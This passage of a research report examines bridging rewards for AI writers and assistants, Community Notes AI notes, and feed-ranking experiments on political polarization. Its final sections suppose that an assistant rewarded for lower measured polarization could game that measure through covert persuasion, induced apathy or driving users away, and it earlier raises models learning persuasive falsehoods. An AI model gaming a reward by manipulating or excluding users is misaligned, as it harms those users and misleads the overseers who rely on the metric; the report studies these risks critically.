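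The developer can also combine the ratings differently without training a new reward model. This matters in the contested local policy example, where the note term on a balanced panel scores answer A higher, as average approval does. To rank B first, the developer would have to use the lower of the two ratings or subtract a penalty for A's one-sided appeal.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the name RLCF for a different method in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained a model on 720,341 pairs of scientific papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, and its most accurate version was right in 82.7% of test pairs. They then trained a second model to propose research ideas that the first one preferred. This rewards popularity within a community. A paper with 100 citations from one school of thought would rank above a paper with 80 citations split evenly between two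 rival schools, although the second has more support across the divide.

### Earlier models that wrote for divided groups

Researchers trained models to find agreement before the term RLCF existed. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote statements to maximize a group's expected approval. Participants gave their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and rated the model's statements. More than 70% of the time, they preferred these statements to ones from models that had only been prompted. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the model was using the opinions it received rather than writing something that anyone would accept.

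*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach into the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion in private. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a personalized reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated ranked-choice election picks the winner. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to draft and select revisions.

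Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group wrote competing statements and could earn a bonus if the others preferred them. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In three more sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Revisions also ranked higher than alternatives the machine wrote without seeing the critiques, so participants weren't simply preferring the later version.

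*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* attributes most of the Habermas Machine's success to its simulated election. The 2022 model combined predicted approval using welfare functions that ranged from a sum to the approval of the most dissatisfied member. The Habermas Machine used rankings instead, partly because it is hard to compare the strength of two people's preferences.

Unlike RLCF, the Habermas Machine uses its predictions to choose among finished drafts, so a wrong prediction can affect only which draft is chosen. With reinforcement learning, the same error can push the model further and further toward whatever the predictor overrates.

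Bridging can also help select statements that people write themselves. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. Participants answered questions and voted on one another's answers, while software inferred the votes they had no time to cast. The researchers then selected answers by ranking them on their lowest agreement in any demographic group. They also made selections using the Community Notes model, so that one wrongly predicted vote in a small group wouldn't exclude a promising answer.

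GPT-4 models merged the selected answers into clearer statements, human experts reviewed them, and participants voted again. At least 84% of participants on every side supported each of the ten final statements. This was a case study with no comparison group, and the participants were peacebuilders, who are probably more willing than most people to look for agreement. However, the final vote tested the merged statements on the people whose views they were meant to represent.

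### AI writers on Community Notes

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can run these AI writers, which write notes on posts that users have flagged or questioned. Human raters judge the notes under the usual rules.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, the company's own Community Writer. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data. CN Grok is the closest known system to RLCF, but Miller and colleagues say only that its training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful" and don't specify the reward or whether it involved predicted ratings by rater type.

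A separate filter in the Community Writer directly predicts whether a note will reach "helpful" status. Once people start rating notes, another model checks every minute how left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters have responded to each one and deletes those that seem likely to fail.

From June 2 to 29, 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using 22% of the ratings. These figures cover the whole system, including the models that choose posts and filter drafts, so they don't measure how much CN Grok's training contributed. The researchers also work on Community Notes.

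Independent evaluations of AI notes have had mixed results. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted the notes of 24 AI accounts over seven months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared notes from the researchers' own AI writer, which ran for three months, with human notes on the same posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied Collaborative Notes, a feature in which AI drafts a note and revises it after people rate it and suggest changes.

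| Evaluation | AI notes | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all AI writers | 31,464 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, one writer, same posts | 1,614 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues, Collaborative Notes | 19,146 versions | 1.8% | 9.0% |

The first two rows seem to conflict because they compare AI notes with different sets of human notes. Human notes succeeded twice as often on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer covered as on posts in general. AI writers mostly work on posts that users have already identified as suspicious, which gives them an advantage in the R Street Institute's comparison. AI notes had a disadvantage in Li and Bakker's comparison, since on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first and the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. The formula penalizes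 notes with few ratings, so the gap in ratings alone could explain much of the difference.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The average note term was then 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. The AI notes also reached "helpful" status slightly more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

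The benefit was also uneven across political groups. The table shows the average ratings implied by Li and Bakker's model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Every group rated AI notes at least as highly as human notes, but the gap between left- and right-leaning users' ratings was 0.11 for AI notes, compared with 0.03 for human notes. The lowest group rating for AI notes was barely higher than the lowest for human notes. The system that wrote the AI notes combined GPT-5-mini with research by Grok and was not trained on Community Notes ratings, so the experiment shows what a well-instructed model can do without RLCF. A bridging reward would have rewarded the model for improving its ratings among right-leaning users.

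Collaborative Notes come closer to a feedback loop. When X launched them in February 2026, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product, called the process "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). De and colleagues found that later versions were significantly better than first drafts. But each revision counts as a new note, and only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for notes written by AI alone. The low success rate is therefore due to a shortage of ratings as well as any weakness in the writing. The notes may still be useful, since 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other proposed note.

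### When agreement makes answers more alike

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize the expected note term would quickly settle on one bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. The policy example shows how a reward meant to reduce polarization can increase homogenization. The table shows the mix of answers after training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.1). The rating gap is the average difference between L's and R's ratings of an answer.

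| Reward | A | B | C | Diversity | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.585 | 0.18 |
| Average approval, or note term on a balanced panel | 59% | 36% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Lower group rating | 16% | 74% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.07 |

After training on the lower rating, most users receive an answer that both groups rate equally, which is what a developer worried about polarization would want. But this training also reduces diversity more than ordinary training does. Without the penalty, everyone would receive B and diversity would be zero.

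A single answer can also become bland by leaving out arguments. Suppose a plain answer gets a rating of 0.65 from both groups, and each argument added for one side raises that side's rating by 0.05 but lowers the other's by 0.10. An answer with one argument for each side would get 0.60 from both, so the model would score higher by including neither. If each argument instead raised its own side's rating by 0.10 and lowered the other's by 0.05, the fuller answer would get 0.70. Whether training favors bland answers therefore depends on whether people penalize arguments they dislike more than they reward those they like, which developers can measure.

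The Habermas Machine is evidence that people can agree on a statement that acknowledges their disagreements. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views, and that after the critique round, the system gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Its task was easier than that of an assistant with millions of users, because a group of five people needs only one statement. Such an assistant could write a balanced answer every time and still give everyone the same one.

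Community Notes has some of the conditions for this kind of convergence. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues describe rules that tie an AI writer's daily note limit to its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If a developer tries an unfamiliar style and the hit rate falls by a few percentage points, the writer could therefore lose most of its output. However, it is unclear whether AI notes have become more alike, because the evaluations concentrate on helpfulness, speed and sources.

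### A bonus for novelty

As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest rewarding notes for a new style, framing or line of research as well as for a high predicted score, but they did not test this. Experiments with DARLING and similar methods show that diversity bonuses can work alongside an ordinary quality score, but they did not use a bridging reward.

Adding a diversity bonus to the bridging score could partly undo the bridging. Suppose a developer adds the earlier bonus, worth 0.25 per answer, to the lower group rating and removes the penalty for straying from the starting model. The system settles at giving answer A about 17% of the time, B 47% and C 37%. Diversity rises from zero to 0.62, but the divisive answer A returns because the bonus rewards new perspectives and polarizing ones alike.

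The developer could instead apply the bonus only to answers that pass a bridging threshold. If both groups had to rate an answer at least 0.55, A would be ineligible, and the system would settle at 55% B and 45% C. Diversity would be 0.495, with no rating gap. A threshold also removes the incentive to make an acceptable answer even more inoffensive. But it can't restore views that one group strongly dislikes, and someone has to decide how much dislike should exclude an answer.

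### Persuasive notes that are wrong

A model that learns what raters find helpful may learn to sound reliable without being reliable. Li and colleagues worry that more capable models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Approval from raters on both sides offers little protection if the same argument misleads everyone.

Raters' comments on current AI notes are fairly reassuring. In Li and Bakker's data, raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources than human notes, and less likely to call them biased. Raters called the note incorrect in a similar share of unfavorable ratings, 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes. The clearest weakness of AI notes was unnecessary correction, often of jokes or opinions. Raters chose "note not needed" in 36.6% of unfavorable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. But these are readers' impressions,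 which a persuasive falsehood would manipulate. Ratings of a source's general reliability also can't show whether a note represents that source correctly.

Li and colleagues propose a debate in which one AI attacks a note's sources and logic, another defends it, and human raters decide. The Community Writer has a narrower check for posts with images or video, in which a model compares screenshots of the post with the cited pages. If a note claims that a photo comes from an earlier event, the source must contain the same photo. This can catch a false match, but a note can cite the right photo and still draw the wrong conclusion. Independent experts would have to check a random sample of published notes to find out how often that happens.

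### Too many notes for too few raters

AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them, and Laprevotte argues that selection has become the main bottleneck. R Street Institute calculates that AI writers have so far needed 304 ratings for each published note, compared with 908 for human writers. Even so, ratings remained scarce in June 2026, when 54% of the notes awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten, the effective minimum for publication.

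R Street Institute estimates that about 6,193 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would have been published if they had received enough ratings. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that received a verdict, which is probably too optimistic, since raters may skip notes they don't find useful.

The Community Writer saves ratings by predicting them. On its largest feed, it submitted notes for only 11.7% of the posts for which it had drafted one. It can also delete a note after three ratings if the model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. People still decide what X publishes, but they never see most of the drafts. If the filter wrongly rejects an unusual approach, there are no ratings to reveal the mistake, and later training data will contain few examples of that approach. Submitting a small random sample of rejected drafts would expose such errors and require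 only a modest number of extra ratings.

Li and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the load. The system could group nearly identical notes and show raters a few distinct ones, or reuse an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. They want people to be able to reject the match between a note and a new post without rejecting the note itself, because an accurate correction can be irrelevant in a new context.

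### Predicted raters on new topics

RLCF relies most on predicted ratings where it has the least data about the raters. A reward model that has learned how left-wing and right-wing raters judge notes about elections may not accurately predict how raters will divide over a new disease or a local dispute. In the town council variant of the policy example, a model that distinguishes only L and R would predict that everyone rates B 0.65 and reward it as if no one opposed it, although half the residents rate it 0.35.

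*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* adds that predictions may be worse for people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to express their views. The system would then treat these people's preferences as less precise or get them wrong, even if its voting rule gave everyone equal weight.

One proposed remedy is to predict a range of possible ratings instead of a single rating. Suppose the model predicts that R will rate A 0.70, give or take 0.25, and B 0.65, give or take 0.05. A has the higher single prediction, but B has the higher lower bound, 0.60 compared with 0.45. Using ranges helps only if they are wider where the model's predictions are less reliable. To check this, a developer can leave whole topics out of the training data, then compare predicted and actual ratings on those topics for each group. Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine on topics absent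 from its training, and its results held up. However, participants first gave their opinions on each new question, whereas an RLCF reward model would have to predict the reactions of people who had not yet said anything about the topic.

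## Testing whether a new objective reduces polarization

Approval from both sides is only a proxy for better relations between them, even when a reward model predicts that approval correctly. To test whether a new objective reduces polarization, researchers have to change what people see and then measure how they feel about one another.

### What an experiment on single users misses

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random sample of users and comparing them with everyone else. This comparison measures the full effect only if treating one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. Such influence, which researchers call interference, is hard to avoid with political attitudes because people talk to one another.

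In the contested local policy example, suppose residents feel 40 points warmer toward their own group than toward the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. Receiving answer B instead of answer A lowers a resident's gap by 1 point. Residents who receive B also speak more mildly to their neighbors, which further lowers everyone's gap in proportion to the share of residents who receive B, up to 2 points if everyone does.

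| Share receiving B | Gap among those with B | Gap among those with A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40.0 | – |
| 10% | 38.8 | 39.8 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 38.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 37.0 | – | – |

An experiment within the town measures a difference of 1 point whatever the share, because the neighbors' influence reaches both groups equally. Switching the whole town to B lowers the gap by 3 points. If B instead caused a backlash that raised everyone's gap by up to 2 points, the experiment would still measure a 1-point improvement, but switching the whole town would widen the gap by 1 point.

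The recommender itself can also cause interference. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how, when a recommender learns from treated and untreated users together, each group's behavior changes what the other group sees. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), only 10% of users received the treatment, which limited this problem but didn't remove it. The researchers therefore consider their estimates of how the recommender adapted to be lower bounds.

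Most experiments are too small or too short to detect two other effects. Creators have little reason to change their posts for a few thousand participants, but they might if a whole platform changed its ranking. And people who have disliked a party for years may not change their minds within a few weeks.

### Experiments on whole communities

One solution is to randomize whole communities, so that people who influence one another receive the same version. Comparing towns where everyone gets B with towns where everyone gets A would show the full 3-point difference, provided the towns don't influence each other.

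Online communities don't have clear borders. Researchers can divide a social network into clusters of closely connected people and randomize the clusters, usually assuming that people are affected only by their direct contacts. But if a person has contacts in five clusters, and each cluster has a 50% chance of treatment, the chance that all five are treated is only 1 in 32. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) examined a network in which only 8% of people had all their contacts inside their own cluster. The assumption about direct contacts is also doubtful for polarization, because reposts and news reports can spread a post to people well beyond its author's contacts.

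Another solution is to vary the share of people treated. In the example, residents who still receive A have a gap of 39.8 points in a town where 10% of people receive B, and 39.0 in a town where 50% do. Their neighbors' influence causes this difference, and extending the line to 100% gives the correct total effect. The extrapolation fails if the influence doesn't grow steadily with adoption, for instance if conversations change only once most people have received B.

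A company can also switch everyone back and forth between two versions. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) recommends such switchback experiments when a treatment changes conditions that all users share. They work better for effects that fade quickly, such as congestion in a delivery service, than for attitudes that persist after the switch.

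Simulations avoid the cost of recruiting people and can cover an entire population. But the researcher has to specify how simulated people influence one another, which is often what the experiment is meant to measure. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe many of the assumptions behind simulations as untestable in *Open Platform Field Experiments*. They see more promise in open platforms such as Bluesky, where outside researchers can run their own feeds for real users. On closed platforms, researchers need either the company's cooperation, which is rare, or software that changes the feed on each participant's computer.

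### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used such software to test five new ranking algorithms, or rankers, on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. The study had 9,386 participants and ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, from September to February.

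Each participant installed a browser extension. When a site sent its first batch of posts, usually about 50, the extension passed them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged and with the same delay, so that a slower feed would not distort the comparison. The researchers randomly assigned individuals rather than communities, with one seventh of the participants in each ranker's group and two sevenths in the control group.

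Participants answered a survey when they joined, and the researchers invited them to answer two more, just before the election and just before the inauguration in January. The researchers compared the change in each person's answers with the change in the control group's. The main measure, an index of affective polarization, combined the gap in warmth toward the two parties and the gap in comfort with having friends from each. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk marking statistically significant results at the 5% level.

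| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable, politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
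| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The average reduction in polarization was 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. The gap in warmth fell by about 1.5 points, from a typical level of 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. However, the change in warmth alone narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

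The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party can also shrink because they like their own party less. Participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by similar amounts, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. A training objective based on the gap would reward both changes equally.

The intervention had no significant overall effect on most other outcomes: well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Short surveys placed in the feeds also detected no effects on these outcomes. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Among participants who did not identify with or lean toward the Democrats, news knowledge fell by about 0.15 standard deviations. This was one of many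 subgroup comparisons, so it could be a chance result, but it deserves another test because an objective that reduces polarization could still erode shared knowledge.

The polarization result could also be a chance finding. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and the p-value for polarization, about 0.02, would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. All five estimates point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent because they share a control group.

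Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The researchers asked them whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on polarization, also had the largest negative effect on these answers, so training on user satisfaction alone would tend to select against it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by almost as much without significantly worsening participants' experience.

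The next table shows changes in active time, in minutes per day.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Published overall effect | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

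Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. On X, the overall increase in engagement was about 19 seconds a day, compared with an average of about 3 minutes. But the published overall figures are almost identical to those for the two Uprank rankers combined, and the simple average of all five effects on X is about 8 seconds. The results for individual rankers are a safer guide, and they show that the effect on engagement depends on both the ranker and the platform.

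### Why Diverse Approval remains uncertain

Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect of the five and was the only one that significantly reduced time on X.

This is weak evidence against bridging. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.046 standard deviations to an increase of 0.024, so the ranker may have had no effect, or it may have worked as well as the average of the five. The study was also too imprecise to show which rankers were better than others.

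The ranker also relied on predictions instead of real ratings. GPT-4o-mini predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the ranker favored posts with a higher minimum score across the two parties. This is the lower-group-rating rule from the policy example, applied to a language model's predictions. The researchers did not systematically check those predictions against people's opinions, so the ranker could have failed because the predictions were wrong, even if real approval from both parties would have helped.

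### How many people such an experiment needs

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups gives the number of people needed in each:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Each group needs n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ² people, where δ is the true effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With δ at 0.027, that is about 21,500 people per group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number.

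A baseline survey can greatly reduce the required sample size. Much of the variation in polarization comes from lasting differences between people, and using each person's earlier answer helps remove that variation. Adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample size by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's first and last scores. Comparing changes in scores, which is closer to what Stray and colleagues did, multiplies it by 2(1 − ρ). The correlations below are assumptions.

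| Correlation | People per group, adjusting for baseline | People per group, comparing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16,100 | 21,500 |
| 0.8 | 7,700 | 8,600 |
| 0.9 | 4,100 | 4,300 |

The required sample sizes count only people who complete the final survey. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 3,739 people did, or about 40% of the sample. At that rate, a group that needs 7,700 completed final surveys has to start with more than 19,000 people. Recruitment for the Challenge was already difficult. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and the researchers spent over $400,000. Their preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had allowed for up to 12,000 completed final surveys.

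Pooling the five rankers gave the study a better chance of detecting an effect than testing each one separately. The published standard error for the pooled effect is 0.012, so if the true effect is 0.027, the study had about a 60% chance of detecting it. For a single ranker, the standard error is about 0.018 and the chance is only about one in three. Diverse Approval would therefore probably have missed significance even if it worked as well as the average ranker. The true effects of the two rankers that were significant are probably smaller than the table suggests, because an estimate had to be at least 0.033 to reach significance, which is more than the pooled effect.

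Randomizing communities takes far more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble one another. If each town has 1,000 participants and 1% of the variation in polarization is between towns, the required sample is 11 times as large, or about 237 towns per group without baseline surveys. But the effect might be larger when everyone is treated. If it tripled, as in the policy example, 27 towns per group would be enough.

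### Why other feed experiments found different results

Earlier experiments seem to have produced conflicting results on whether feeds affect polarization. They tested different changes for different lengths of time, and most could not have detected an effect as small as 0.027.

| Experiment | Participants | Length of treatment | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
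| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 7 days | Far fewer hostile political posts, or more of them | About 2 points warmer or colder toward the other party |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | A third less content from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | X's algorithm switched on or off | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on three platforms | 3 to 4 months by the last survey | Five new rankers | Gap about 1.5 points smaller |

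*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; study published in *Science* in 2025) reports the most direct change to the feed. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. For one group, the researchers moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. These participants ended the week 2.11 points warmer toward the other party than their control group. In a parallel experiment, participants who saw more such posts ended it 2.48 points colder. Neither change significantly affected engagement.

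The 2020 Facebook experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) changed whose posts people saw, not how hostile the posts were. It reduced the share of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54% to 36%. Most of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources rather than the other side. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, whereas it averaged 32% in Piccardi and colleagues' sample, which excluded people with few political posts.

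Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is about 4 points in the warmth gap, based on the variation that Stray and colleagues measured. The null result is therefore compatible with both positive findings. It is good evidence only against a large effect from like-minded sources.

Other experiments in the same 2020 project replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones or removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Neither change significantly reduced polarization. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives interference as one explanation for the chronological result, since participants still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency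 changes to its ordinary algorithm during the study, after the election, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison was therefore partly with an unusually cautious feed.

The experiment on X shows another reason switching off an algorithm may change little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for existing users had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off. People who had chosen different feeds before the experiment may also differ in ways that the researchers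 didn't measure.

Neither switch changed affective polarization. A training objective that measured only the gap in warmth would therefore not have penalized X's algorithm, even though the algorithm was moving opinions in one direction.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* assigned 2,000 partisans to one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks. After the 2024 election, the engagement-based feed made people think the two sides disliked each other more. A feed that gave less weight to extreme users improved people's understanding of what others consider acceptable but did not significantly reduce animosity. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, more than seven times the average effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

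Duration alone can't explain the differences, since the shortest experiment found one of the clearest effects. The amount of political content people saw may matter more. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only through its website, and participants averaged 44 minutes a day on X. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension recorded about 8.5 minutes a day on all three sites combined.

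### Whether platform-wide use would have larger effects

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons why the research team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker for everyone: the extension could not change feeds on phones, people who are less polarized share less polarizing material, and creators would adapt to the new ranking.

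The argument about phones is the most convincing. Participants only had to do 30% of their social media use on a computer, so for some of them, most of what they saw never changed. If half of an average participant's use was on a phone and the effect is proportional to exposure, covering both devices would double the effect to about 0.05 standard deviations. The effect could grow less than proportionally, because the hundredth constructive post may add less than the first.

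The second reason has some support from related experiments on what people like and share, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not test it. Its roughly 7,000 treated participants were scattered among hundreds of millions of users, so most of their contacts still had the old ranker. The study therefore measures the effect of changing one person's feed while almost everybody else's stays the same.

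Creators' responses to a new objective could strengthen or weaken its effect on polarization. Journalists and politicians might write more constructively to reach a wider audience, or they might produce the "bridging-bait" that Ovadya and Thorburn warned about. No creator had a reason to do either during the experiment.

Platform-wide use could also cause harms that individual users wouldn't notice. Diverse Approval took its replacement posts from a single pool shared by all participants, with no personalization. If a whole platform did the same, millions of people might see the same few political posts, which could reduce polarization but increase homogenization. Users might also leave for a platform they enjoy more.

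The experiment supports the conclusion that an effect was present while the rankers were running, which is weaker than the team's claim that the effects of an algorithm change are permanent and possibly compounding. Its estimate averages the two later surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect was growing. For three of the rankers, changes on Facebook had begun only about a week before the first of these surveys. There was no survey after the extension stopped working, so the experiment also can't show whether the effect lasted. The team is now developing feeds for Bluesky users, which could allow longer tests. Letting people choose a feed would not be enough to test its effect, because those who choose a bridging feed may already be less hostile.

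### From feeds to chatbots

Much of the method carries over to chatbots, including random assignment, baseline surveys and several months of ordinary use, but the size of the effect may differ. A ranker selects from posts that other people wrote and shows them to users who didn't ask for them, while a chatbot writes its own answer, usually to a question that the user chose. Many users may never ask a chatbot about politics.

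Recent chatbot experiments mostly test short conversations designed to change attitudes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot that either played a typical Republican or debated whether cats are better than dogs. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) surveyed 1,983 people in its first wave and 1,627 in a later one. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants had up to two sessions, and the median conversation lasted about 16 minutes. Of the 527 people in the first session, 350 completed the second.

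These studies can show that a conversation is capable of changing how people feel about the other party, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a new training objective slightly changes an assistant's everyday answers. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which interventions against polarization, most of them one-time experiences, reduced the warmth gap by an average of 5.4 points. That is more than three times their own result, but the review raised doubts about whether such effects last.

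A closer equivalent of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would give people free access for several months to one of two assistants, which could be trained on average approval and on the lower group rating, respectively. If the second assistant reduced polarization by 0.10 standard deviations among people who ask political questions, but only a quarter of participants asked any, the average effect would be 0.025. Without baseline surveys, detecting that effect would take about 25,000 people per assistant. Recruiting only people who already ask political questions would reduce this to about 1,600, but the result would apply only to them.

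The two assistants would have to learn from separate feedback, or each group's ratings would change the other group's answers. Researchers could instead freeze both models during the trial, but they would then miss any cycle in which users and models gradually push each other apart, as in Törnberg and colleagues' simulations. Measuring effects on the wider population would require randomizing whole towns and surveying residents who never use either assistant, since any effect on those residents must have reached them through other people.

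## When the reward encourages manipulation, and who may set the target

An experiment can show that a new objective lowers measured polarization without showing how. If developers then train an assistant to lower that measure across a population, they reward it for changing people by any means that works. The assistant could lower the score by helping opponents understand each other, but it could also use covert persuasion, make users lose interest in politics, or drive away the most polarized users.

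### How an average falls when people leave

Suppose 90 users have a polarization score of 40 and 10 have a score of 90. The mean is 45. If the 10 leave, the mean falls to 40, although nobody's score has changed. That five-point drop is more than three times the average effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

Losing a user has the same effect on the mean as changing that user's score to the average of the remaining users. If one of the ten leaves, the mean falls by about 0.45 points. To get the same drop by persuasion, the system would have to lower that person's score from 90 to about 44.5, which is probably harder than annoying them until they cancel.

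| What happens | Mean of current users | Mean of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 45 |
| The ten leave, unchanged | 40 | 45 |
| The ten leave for a partisan service and rise to 95 | 40 | 45.5 |
| Ten of the 90 lose interest in politics and fall to 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Covert persuasion lowers every score by 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Good arguments lower every score by 5 | 40 | 40 |

Following the original 100 people wherever they go exposes the departures. It doesn't distinguish apathy from reconciliation, or covert persuasion from good arguments.

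Bridging scores have the same weakness. In the contested local policy example, suppose half of group R rates answer A 0.70 and the other half rates it 0.30, for an average of 0.50. If the second half stops using the assistant, R's average rating of A rises to 0.70. A then beats B, which both groups rate 0.65, even under the rule that counts only the lower of the two groups' ratings.

### Systems that change who uses them

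*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they later receive. An algorithm can change who uses it or what its existing users want. It has an incentive to do so whenever the change would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the learning method would not discover it, even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

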